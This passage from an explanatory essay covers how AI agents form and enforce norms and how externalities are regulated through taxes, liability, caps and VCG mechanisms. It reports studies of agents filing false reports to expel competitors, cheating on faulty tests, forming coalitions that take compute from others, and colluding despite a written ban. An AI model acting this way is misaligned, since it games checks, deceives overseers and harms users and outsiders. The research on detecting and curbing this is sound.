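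The agents did better when their instructions included a sentence on what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, but the sentence also gave the agents the largest sustainable catch. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that large models could sustain the lake's fish stock with or without the sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. That suggests the smaller models mostly needed help with the arithmetic. The study also found that strong models could lead weaker ones in the same group to behave more like them.

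In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents turn their norms into binding laws by writing them as short computer programs and passing them by majority vote. When the lake could feed everyone, lawmaking raised the number of communities that survived without starvation from 21 of 40 to 30, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the sustainable catch fell to 28 units a round and the five agents needed 35, only 1 of 40 communities survived with lawmaking, and none survived without it.

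Rehm's measure of survival counts agents that starve but not agents that the others expel. With extended reasoning on, 11 of 40 communities survived the shortage, and all 11 had reduced their membership. When communities started with a reserve of 100 units, 11 also survived, and 10 of those kept all five members. A norm can therefore look successful only because the agents it harms no longer belong to the group.

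How the voters treated those agents depended heavily on what the ballot showed. In a controlled test, agents approved an expulsion law on 8% of ballots when a preview named the victim, and on 55% when the expulsion would happen in some later round. Access to the law's full code did not close the gap. The ten households would normally be in the worse position, that of the unnamed victim, because a freight contract doesn't name the people the freight will keep awake.

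### Punishing one another

Norms among people depend partly on members who will punish others even at a loss to themselves. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model chose between a group that let members reward and punish one another and a group that didn't. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members split it equally. Each token an agent spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1.

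Agents using Llama-3.3-70B, a model not specially trained to reason, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with a similar design. Agents using o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed 5.4 and often explained that giving nothing would earn them the most. These models are now old, and two of the reasoning models played only once, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. In Rehm's fishery, by contrast, extended reasoning helped communities survive.

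Every model also relied more on rewards than on punishment to enforce cooperation, whereas people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Rewards can sustain cooperation within a group, but they are less effective against an agent that gains more by breaking the norm than others will offer it to comply.

When models do punish, they may do it badly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish lowered models' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens but raised people's by about 12. The models tended to punish the wrong targets. Models may also not think of peer punishment unprompted. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules to adopt but never proposed that members pay to punish each other. All the penalties they suggested were for an administrator to apply.

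### Reports as a weapon

Reporting a rule-breaker can cost less than punishing one. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, wrote norms for the agents but relied on the agents to report violations. If a report succeeded, its target dropped out and earned nothing for the rest of the run. They tried this in three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- **Social media.** Agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules and forbid, among other things, deceptive claims.
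- **Chatbots.** Pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- **Fishing.** Agents share a lake, as in GovSim. The norms come from a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries.

Half the agents in each environment were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt produced one kind by training a model on bad advice and insecure code that were unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. They produced three other kinds with prompts, which ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to misuse the reporting system.

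At first, any report removed its target. The agents trained on bad advice soon filed false reports against their competitors, although their training had nothing to do with reporting. In the social media and chatbot environments, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. On the lake, agents with the same training reported mostly real violations. An advertiser gains when any competitor is removed, while a fisher gains most when the one removed was overfishing. But agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt filed so many false reports on the lake that most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

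A two-run limit on the truck route could fail in the same way. Suppose a shipper and carrier that keep to the limit earn 20 a week and have a chance *r* each week of being removed by a false report. A pair that runs six trucks earns 36 a week and has a weekly chance *s* of being removed. The pairs last 1/*r* and 1/*s* weeks on average, so, ignoring discounting, they earn an average of 20/*r* and 36/*s* in total. Keeping to the limit therefore pays more only if *s* is more than 1.8 times *r*, and running six trucks pays more if false reports remove honest pairs almost as quickly as accurate reports remove cheats.

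### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. They started with Naive, in which every report removes its target. In Checked, a small language model reads the target's recent actions and removes the target only if those actions clearly break a norm. Checked doesn't penalize false reporters, so they can try again in the next round. Backfire also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report.

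The remaining two, RepVote and EscRepVote, give each agent a reputation for accurate reporting. When an agent files a report, its reputation counts towards a total for the target, and a check takes place only when that total reaches a threshold. Afterwards, the reputations of all the reporters who contributed go up or down, depending on whether the check supported them. The formula is

reputation = (*α* + *v*) / (*α* + *β* + *v* + penalty)

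where *v* is the number of the agent's reports that a check has upheld. The prior, written (*α*, *β*), is the record a new agent starts with. Ye and Steinhardt used (2, 1), as if every newcomer had already filed two valid reports and one false one. That gives a starting reputation of 2/3, or 0.67. They set the threshold at the same value, so one newcomer's report is enough to prompt a check.

The penalty depends on *f*, the number of false reports, and in two of the versions on a factor *k*, which Ye and Steinhardt set at 3:

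- **Symmetric:** the penalty is *f*, so a false report weighs the same as a valid one.
- **Asymmetric:** the penalty is *kf*, so each false report weighs three times as much.
- **Escalating:** the penalty is *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), so the first false report weighs 3, the second 6, the third 9 and so on.

RepVote uses the symmetric version and EscRepVote the escalating one. Ye and Steinhardt analysed the asymmetric version mathematically as a step between them.

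For an agent with four valid reports and two false ones, the numerator is 2 + 4 = 6 in every version, and the denominator is 7 plus the penalty.

| Version | Penalty | Reputation | Valid reports needed to offset 2 false ones | Valid reports needed to offset 10 false ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | 2 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 4 | 20 |
| Asymmetric | 6 | 6/13 = 0.46 | 12 | 60 |
| Escalating | 9 | 6/16 = 0.38 | 18 | 330 |

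Under symmetric updating, this agent has the same reputation as a newcomer, and its next report will be enough to trigger a check. It can keep filing false reports indefinitely if it files two valid ones for each. Under the other two versions, another agent has to report the same target before a check takes place. The asymmetric version still lets an agent offset each false report with six valid ones. With escalating penalties, no fixed ratio is enough, because each false report takes more valid ones to offset than the last.

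This also penalizes honest agents that occasionally make mistakes. A reporter that is wrong once in every 20 reports falls below its starting reputation with its sixth mistake, after 120 reports. That hardly matters in a run of 15 rounds, but a platform that operates for years would probably have to let old mistakes expire.

Ye and Steinhardt tested the mechanisms in 12 settings, which combined three environments with four kinds of bad actor. They scored each mechanism on how well it removed agents that broke norms while keeping those that didn't. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

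| Mechanism | Lowest score in 12 settings | Highest score in 12 settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first in five, all with agents whose prompts encouraged them to misuse reports, because such agents file many false reports and Backfire quickly removes them. But Backfire also produced the worst single result, 0.72, in the chatbot environment with agents trained on bad advice. It can expel a good agent for one honest mistake or because of an error by the checker. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report and only gives that agent's later reports less weight.

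EscRepVote is a good choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad actor to expect. The experiments show less about deterrence, because the bad agents behaved badly as a result of their training or prompts. The scores therefore measure how well a mechanism gets rid of such agents, not how many others it would deter from behaving badly. The checker could also be a weak point, since Ye and Steinhardt didn't test agents that set out to fool it.

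### How cheating spreads

Agents can also learn from one another that a written norm doesn't count. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tricks such as recognising the faulty test and returning the answer it expected. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem.

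Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the teams that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given only that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record without the sentence.

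Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

In Bicchieri's terms, the record affects both expectations that support a social norm. A teammate's cheat shows what others do, and the "accepted" label suggests what they approve of. If the cheat is rejected, the agent still sees the example but no longer sees approval. The agents may also have just been copying a method that worked, after finding that correct code failed. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it again, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Much of the effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on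 other agents.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where planted honest agents warned the others about the faulty test. The timing of such warnings matters, because in a separate experiment 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record carried no labels, but 82% did if the cheat was already labelled as accepted.

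The habit of cheating didn't always last. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Not every model cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats much more often than an OpenAI model, so which models cheat most may depend on the task.

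A freight platform could make the same mistake as Vaid's testing system. If it automatically marks contracts as accepted when the price and delivery times are in order, a six-run contract gets the same label as a two-run contract. Agents reading the platform's records might then conclude that the limit on night runs isn't serious.

### Queues, promises and coalitions

Norms can emerge even when the designer has given agents another way to settle conflicts. In *SCARCE* (2026), Kumar, Abebe and colleagues gave five coding agents separate tasks, each with a deadline, and a single machine to run their programs on. The agents bid credits for time on the machine, could send private messages, and then voted on who should go first. Their instructions made the bids the main basis for the decision.

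The agents added rules of their own. Many let the shortest job go first, and some broke ties by task number and later cited this as the established practice. Agents using newer, larger models also exchanged favours and protected their reputations. One reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" and gave up a better position to keep a promise.

Kumar and colleagues used language models to classify what happened in each round of negotiation. The table gives the percentage of rounds with each kind of behaviour.

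| Model | Exchanging favours | Forming a coalition | Coalition shuts others out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 14% | 2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 27% | none |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 16% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna and Haiku 4.5 | none | none | none |

The last column counts coalitions whose members let a favoured agent use the machine even though others had similar claims to it. Such coalitions were uncommon, but they moved computing time from some users to others without anyone's permission. Two agents taking turns at the front of the queue resemble two builders taking turns winning contracts, and the users whose agents are left out are third parties. Even an agent's own user can lose out when the agent keeps its promises to other agents.

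GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions and exchanged favours only when they could remember earlier rounds, and some of these relationships later broke down into bidding wars. An operator could therefore prevent most coalitions by wiping the agents' memories, but would also lose the useful promises.

Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether the agents' norms help or harm overall. To find out, they would have to compare how much work all the agents finish with and without the norms. They also worry that in mixed groups, users of cheaper models might lose out because their agents can't join the coalitions that stronger agents form.

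### People outside the population

The norms that emerged in these experiments concerned the agents' own affairs, such as how much fish to take or whose turn it was. The agents formed them through their own payoffs, promises and punishments, to which outsiders contribute nothing. Norms among agents could also work against outsiders. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes a scenario in which agents in social welfare end up practising implicit social scoring.

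Designers can write norms that protect outsiders. Ye and Steinhardt's advertising rules protected viewers, who had no way to report violations. The agents had a reason to report them, because they gained when a competitor disappeared. Carriers competing for the same shipper would have a similar reason to report a carrier that ran six trucks. But if they all wanted to run six, they might do better by tacitly agreeing not to report each other.

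Vinitsky and colleagues suggest letting people help enforce norms. Their agents learn from any public sanction, so people could sanction machines through the same channel the machines use, much as drivers honk at one another. Suppose each household on the truck route could register disapproval of a truck. If the households objected to the third truck in a week but not to the first two, such agents could learn to expect disapproval for a third truck and start penalising each other for sending one.

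Disapproval restrains agents only if it makes them worse off. Honking works because drivers dislike it, but a freight agent loses nothing from a complaint unless somebody ties complaints to its rewards. The households also have a reason to object to every truck, since even the first one wakes them. Agents penalized for each complaint would learn to send no trucks, and the social surplus would be 0 instead of the 4 that two runs produce. A reputation formula wouldn't prevent this, because it would reduce the influence of a household that complained about trucks that never came, but not of one that accurately reported every truck and wanted the road closed at night.

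## Taxes, liability, caps and bans

A household's complaint about lost sleep restrains a freight company only if someone makes it affect the company's profits. A government can do this by law through central regulation, meaning rules, charges or penalties that one authority sets and enforces over everyone in a system. Such regulation doesn't depend on the goodwill of the people it governs. But the authority has to know roughly how much harm there is and want to reduce it, and critics have doubted that authorities meet either condition.

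### A charge for every run

Pigou proposed taxing each unit of a harmful activity by the harm that one more unit does, which is 8 per run on the truck route. If the tax is *t* per run, the shipper and the carrier together keep 12*q* − *q*² − *tq*, which is largest when *q* = 6 − *t*/2.

| Tax per run | Runs a week | Tax paid | Shipper and carrier keep | Social surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
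| 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 | −12 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tax of 4 has the same effect on the number of trucks as building a weight of 0.5 into the agents, but the companies can't escape the tax by switching to an agent with a lower weight.

The 16 that the companies pay at two runs is not a loss to society, because somebody receives it. The money covers the households' losses exactly if the government divides it among them, but the households go uncompensated if the treasury keeps it.

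Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and that no central authority can gather it all. The tax avoids half of this problem, because an authority that charges 8 doesn't need to know what any run is worth. The shipper and the carrier will work that out. But the authority does need to know how badly ten households sleep. It can't learn this by adjusting the tax and counting trucks, because that shows only what the runs are worth to the companies.

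Hayek's alternative was the price system, which brings scattered knowledge together without a planner, but quiet on this road is not traded, so it has no market price. The authority's estimate can also be fairly wrong and still help, since even a tax of 4, half the right figure, leaves society 12 better off than no tax.

### Damages after the fact

Under liability, the households sue and the companies pay for the harm they have done. If the households always win, each run costs the companies 8 in damages, and they stop at two runs. If the households can prove only half the time whose trucks woke them, the expected cost is 4 per run, and the companies choose four runs, as they do under the mistaken tax.

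Courts can correct for this by awarding double damages. The companies then pay 16 per run half the time, an expected cost of 8, and go back to two runs. In general, the right award is the harm divided by the probability of having to pay it. *Deterrence and Damages*, a law review article, calls this the multiplier principle. In its example, a violation has a 25% chance of being punished, so the penalty would be four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies damages above the victim's loss only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. A carrier that gets sued every time because its name is on its trucks should pay 8 per run, however blameworthy its conduct.

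The principle is harder to apply when the probability is very low. A household that has lost 1.6 won't hire a lawyer to recover it, so unless the ten households sue together, the companies may almost never pay. Multiplying the damages by 50 would help only if the carrier had enough assets to pay them.

A negligence rule needs less enforcement. Suppose the court sets two runs as the reasonable limit. The companies owe nothing if they stay within it, but if they exceed it they owe 8 for every run, including the first two. At two runs they keep 20. If they exceed the limit and lose in court half the time, they do best with four runs, which leaves them 16 on average. They therefore stay at two without any multiplier. However, the court has to know that two is the right number, and the households get no compensation for the 16 they lose.

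### Caps, permits and bans

A regulator can also limit the companies to two runs. They keep the full 20, compared with 4 under the tax, so they have good reason to prefer the cap. The cap still needs a penalty to deter violations. A third run is worth 7 to the companies, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 14.

With several shippers, the regulator must also decide which of them may use the road. Suppose six shippers each want to make one run, worth 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 respectively. If the regulator gives the two places to the last two shippers, their combined gain is 4 and the households lose 16. But if the places are permits that their holders can sell, the first two shippers will buy them at a price between 7 and 9. The combined gain rises to 20 and the noise stays the same. This system is called cap and trade, and the regulator doesn't need to know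 which runs are most valuable to use it.

Trading permits can increase harm when the harm depends on who holds them. If a carrier on a road with one house sells a permit to a carrier on a road with ten, the number of trucks doesn't change, but the harm from that run rises from 0.8 to 8. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can be better than tradable ones when the things they regulate are not perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate between permits reflects the expected difference in benefits.

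A complete ban gives a social surplus of 0, which is 4 less than the best cap gives but 12 more than leaving the companies alone. Bans are most suitable when even the first unit does more harm than good, as with the petrol stations' price agreement. They can also be easier to enforce. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives the example of an open-pit mine, where inspectors can hardly measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but can easily check what equipment the mine has installed. Similarly, anyone who is awake can notice a truck breaking a ban, but enforcing a cap takes more work because someone has to count each carrier's runs.

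Coase objected that regulation has its own costs, which may exceed the harm it prevents. On the truck route, a cap of two is worth 16 a week compared with no regulation, and a ban is worth 12. If the cap costs 5 a week more to run than the ban, the ban is the better choice. If each would cost more than 16 a week, the authority should not regulate the road. Coase didn't oppose regulation in general. He thought it was particularly likely to help in cases like smoke, which affects too many people for private bargaining to work.

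### When a tax is better than a cap

If the regulator knows everything, a tax of 8 and a cap of 2 produce the same number of trucks. Weitzman pointed out that choosing the right price generally takes the same information as choosing the right quantity. The two instruments differ when the regulator must commit to one before it knows all the facts.

The regulator expects the companies' marginal gain, meaning what a little more trucking adds to their private surplus, to start at 12 and fall by 2 with each run. Suppose it actually starts at 14 or 10.

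| Marginal gain starts at | Best number of runs | Social surplus with a tax of 8 | Social surplus with a cap of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the tax, the companies run three trucks when freight is unusually valuable and one when it isn't, which is the best number in each case. The cap keeps them at two, so the result is 1 below the best in both cases.

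Weitzman derived a general formula for the difference. In terms of the truck example, it is

advantage of the tax = *v*(*g* − *h*) / 2*g*²

where *v* is the variance of the marginal gain around the regulator's estimate, *g* is how fast the marginal gain falls with each run, and *h* is how fast the marginal harm rises. If 14 and 10 are equally likely, *v* is 4, because each is 2 away from the estimate of 12. The marginal gain falls by 2 per run, and the marginal harm is always 8, so *h* is 0. The formula gives 4 × 2 / 8 = 1, as in the table.

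The cap has the advantage instead when marginal harm rises faster than marginal gain falls. Suppose the households can mostly sleep through one truck but not through three, so that the total harm is 2*q*² instead of 8*q*. The marginal harm at two runs is still 8, so a regulator would still choose a tax of 8 or a cap of 2. But marginal harm now rises by 4 with each run, and the formula gives −1. If the marginal gain starts at 14, the tax leads to three runs and a social surplus of 15, while the cap gives 16. If it starts at 10, the tax gives 7 and the cap gives 8.

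A cap is safer when going slightly over the right number would be very damaging. Weitzman also describes the opposite case, where the danger is falling short, using the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Paying a set price per flight might attract too few planes, which would be disastrous, so it is better to order the number required.

Uncertainty about the harm alone favours neither a tax nor a cap. If each run really costs the households 10, a tax of 8 and a cap of 2 both still lead to two runs, so they are equally wrong. But a cap tends to do better if the harm and the companies' gain rise together. In summer, fruit spoils quickly and people sleep with their windows open, so under a fixed tax the companies would send more trucks just when the noise was worst.

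Instead of setting a single price or a single quantity, the regulator could charge the companies for the total harm at each number of runs. If the harm from *q* runs is 2*q*², the charge would be 2 for one run, 8 in total for two and 18 for three. The companies' profit after the charge would equal the social surplus, so they would choose the best number of runs whatever freight was worth. The regulator would need to find out only the harm, and it could try asking the households.

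### Asking people what they would lose

People who report their own losses have an obvious reason to exaggerate. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, removes it by extending the idea of the tax to everyone who influences the decision:

1. Each participant reports how much it would gain or lose from each possible number of runs.
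2. The authority chooses the number with the highest reported total.
3. Each participant pays whatever its own report costs the others: the best total they could have had without it, minus the total they get.

If everyone is honest and the two companies take part as a single participant, the authority chooses two runs. Without the companies there would be no trucks, and the households would lose nothing instead of 16, so the companies pay 16, the same as under the tax.

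Without one of the households, the reported harm would be 7.2 per run and the best number of runs would be 2.4 a week, or twelve every five weeks. The others' total would then be 5.76, compared with 20 − 14.4 = 5.6 at two runs. The household pays the 0.16 difference for its influence on the decision. This leaves it 1.76 worse off than with no trucks, but if it had stayed out of the process, the 2.4 runs would have left it 1.92 worse off.

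A household that exaggerates its losses gets fewer trucks, but its payment rises by more than the reduction is worth to it. If it claims to lose 1.8 per run instead of 0.8, the number of runs falls to 1.5. It saves 0.4 in lost sleep, but its payment rises from 0.16 to 0.81. Ausubel and Milgrom give the general proof in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. A participant's report affects its payment only through the decision. After paying, the participant is left with the sum of its own true value and the others' reported values, minus an amount it can't affect. If it reports honestly, the authority maximises that sum, so no other report can leave it better off, whatever the others report.

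The proof assumes that participants know what the outcome is worth to them, that a payment doesn't change that value, and that the authority follows the formula. It also assumes that participants act independently, each under one name. If two neighbours both claim 1.8, the number of trucks falls to one a week. Each neighbour then loses 0.8 in sleep and pays 0.81, leaving each 0.15 better off than if both were honest. If all ten households claim 2, there are no trucks and nobody pays, because leaving out any single household wouldn't change the result. One household could achieve the same by registering under ten names. Ausubel and Milgrom list collusion and false identities among the reasons hardly anyone uses the mechanism.

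### What to do with the money

The companies' payments of 16 and the households' combined 1.6 total 17.6. If none of that money were returned, the companies and households together would be at 4 − 17.6 = −13.6, slightly worse off than with six unregulated trucks. But the authority can't simply hand it back. If everyone received an equal share, a household would do better by claiming to lose about 0.53 per run instead of 0.8, because more trucks would mean more money to divide.

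Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, wrote that the money their process collects must go to people who don't vote, or be wasted. They added that sharing it equally among voters would do little harm if there were more than about 100 of them. The underlying limit is the Green-Laffont theorem, under which no mechanism can always make efficient decisions, make honesty everyone's best policy and balance its budget exactly (*Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects*, 2014).

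Partial refunds are possible if nobody's refund depends on their own report. In *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, Guo (2026) credits one such rule to Cavallo. It gives each participant an equal share of the smallest total the authority could have collected, given what the others reported. On the truck route, this would return about 5.2 of the 17.6, all of it to the households. For yes-or-no decisions on public projects, such as building a bridge, Guo proved that the share of welfare lost in this way can shrink towards zero as the number of participants grows. But the guarantee improves extremely slowly, and it provides little assurance for a group of eleven.

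The payments are smaller when no participant does most of the harm. Tideman (1983) tried the mechanism on real decisions in groups of 10 to 60 people, and the payments came to 3.04% of the net value of the efficient decisions. The outcome differed from majority rule about one time in ten, and these differences improved efficiency by 2.25%. If the money had been thrown away, the groups would therefore have done slightly better under majority rule. Some participants liked being able to show how strongly they felt, while others strongly resented the departure from one person, one vote.

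### Sulphur dioxide

The United States ran one of the largest tests of cap and trade. Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and people living downwind have no part in the sale of electricity. A 1990 law set out to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. From 1995 it covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, and from 2000 about 3,200 units, with a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year. Each plant received free permits that it could use, sell or save for later.

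*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that SO2 emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal plants generated 25% more electricity. By 2010 emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons. Monitors ran continuously in the plants, the fine was $2,000 for each ton emitted without a permit, and compliance was nearly 100%.

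The programme cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, and estimates of its benefits range from $59 billion to $116 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from better human health, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in. Lakes and forests, which the law was meant to protect, recovered much more slowly than expected.

Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to railway deregulation rather than the cap, because deregulation had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. They put the savings from trading at 15% to 90% compared with more rigid rules. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) used plants' actual choices in 2002 to estimate that trading saved $200 million that year compared with a uniform emissions standard. That is much less than earlier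 studies had predicted, though Chan and colleagues consider it a lower bound.

Trading also moved pollution to more populated areas, because plants in the thinly populated West sold permits to plants in the Midwest and East. Chan and colleagues estimate that health damage in 2002 was $2.1 billion, or about 2%, higher than if every plant had kept to its own allocation. They warn against subtracting this from the $200 million, because the two figures cover different sets of plants and are measured against different alternatives. Still, permits that allowed less pollution in crowded regions would probably have done more good.

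The permit market partly answers Hayek, because regulators could see from the price what it cost to remove another ton. Schmalensee and Stavins note that the law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no power to act on this information. Benefits more than fifty times the costs suggest that the cap was much too loose. When the agency tried to tighten it under another part of the law, a court struck down its rule in July 2008, and the permit price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. By 2012 permits were selling for 56 cents, because newer regulations had left them with almost no use.

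Emissions nevertheless kept falling under those regulations, to 852,000 tons in 2022, 93% below 1995 (EPA, *Power Sector Programs Progress Report*, 2024). The trend has since reversed. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reports that emissions from coal-fired plants rose from 597,000 tons in 2024 to 705,000 in 2025. Much of the increase probably came from burning more coal, since coal-fired generation grew by 13%, but the government was also weakening pollution rules and keeping plants open past their planned retirement.

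### Regulators who serve the industry

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them, which economists call regulatory capture. On the truck route, the companies would gain 16 a week if the regulator raised the cap from two runs to six, and 32 if it abolished the tax. They could profitably spend up to those amounts on lobbying. The households would lose 32 in total but only 3.2 each, and each would prefer to leave the campaigning to the others, as it would with bargaining.

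The sulphur dioxide law shows some of this influence. Schmalensee and Stavins write that it encouraged plants to install equipment to clean their exhaust gases instead of switching fuel, to protect producers of high-sulphur coal. This may have raised the cost of the programme. Giving the permits away was also a political choice, since power companies would have strongly opposed buying them at auction. But it kept the companies' support without letting them emit more in total, which seems a reasonable concession to get the law passed.

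If a regulator is so captured that it allows six trucks, the households are no worse off than they would be without a regulator, except for the cost of its salary. Capture can leave them worse off if established carriers get rules that keep new ones out, as Stigler feared. Fixed rules offer some protection, because officials with less discretion have fewer favours to give. Weitzman similarly suggested that an agency free to adjust a pollution tax might be more likely to give in to special interests than a legislature setting a limit. But fixed rules are also hard to improve. The cap that EPA couldn't loosen for the coal industry also had to stay where it was when the health evidence came in.

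## Central regulation of AI agents

An authority that governs software agents can work much faster than the regulators of sulphur dioxide could. It can test a tax on copies of the agents, change a platform's rules overnight and read every offer the agents make there. Researchers have built planners that learn taxes by trial and error, and platform operators and governments are working out rules for agents already in use.

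### Taxes that a program learns

A planner looking for the best tax has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. The agents do whatever is best for themselves under the current tax, and the planner chooses the tax that leads to the best result once they have responded. On the truck route, with a tax of *t* per run:

- The companies choose *q* to maximise 12*q* − *q*² − *tq*.
- The planner chooses *t* to maximise 4*q* − *q*², given the *q* that the companies will choose.

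Anyone with these formulas can calculate that the answer is a tax of 8. A learning planner doesn't have the formulas, so it sets a tax, observes the result and adjusts the tax.

Finding the right tax is difficult because the agents are learning too. Suppose the planner raises the tax from 0 to 8 and the companies' agents take a few weeks to adapt. In the first week, six trucks still run and the social surplus is still −12, so a hasty planner would conclude that the tax does nothing. If it then tries a different tax every week, the agents never settle and the planner learns nothing useful about any of the taxes.

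*The AI Economist* (2022), by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, is the best-known early example of central regulation of AI agents. Its simulated workers, who varied in skill, gathered and traded wood and stone and earned coins by building houses. A planner learned to set income tax rates for seven brackets, and the revenue was shared equally. To keep the learning stable, the researchers first trained the workers without taxes and then phased the taxes in. A 2020 version of the paper reported that equality multiplied by productivity was 16% higher under the learned taxes than under a formula based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's work. The workers also learned to avoid some tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

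*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate both the workers and the planner that taxed them. Up to 100 simulated workers, with backgrounds drawn from US census statistics, decided how much to work. The planner proposed tax rates and repeatedly revised them based on the results. Total welfare was higher than under Saez's rates, and higher still when the workers could vote periodically.

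A language model playing a nurse may not respond to taxes as a nurse would. This matters less when the taxpayers are AI agents, because the planner can test a tax on the same software it will later govern.

A learned tax is only as good as the planner's objective. If the objective on the truck route includes the companies' profits and the tax revenue but not the households, the planner maximises 12*q* − *q*² and learns to charge nothing. If it maximises only revenue, it learns to charge 6, which raises 18 and leaves three trucks on the road. The households are better off under the revenue-only planner, but only by coincidence, since neither objective includes them.

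### Rules that a platform enforces

The operator of a marketplace can see every trade and can fine or suspend an agent without going to court. *Institutional AI* tested how well these powers curb collusion. In its experiment, two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where the models divided up the market. *Institutional AI* used small models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in six pairings, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules.

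Under the first condition, the firms were free to do as they liked. Under the second condition, their prompts included a ban on collusion, with no penalties for breaking it. Under the third condition, a program monitored market shares and how far each firm specialised. It issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort a suspension. Firms could earn credits towards smaller fines by competing again for two rounds. Each run was scored from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

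| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban on collusion hardly helped, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. This is evidence against relying on a paragraph in the prompt to restrain agents. It is weaker evidence about agents whose developers have trained them to obey the law, since training can shape behavior more thoroughly than a prompt.

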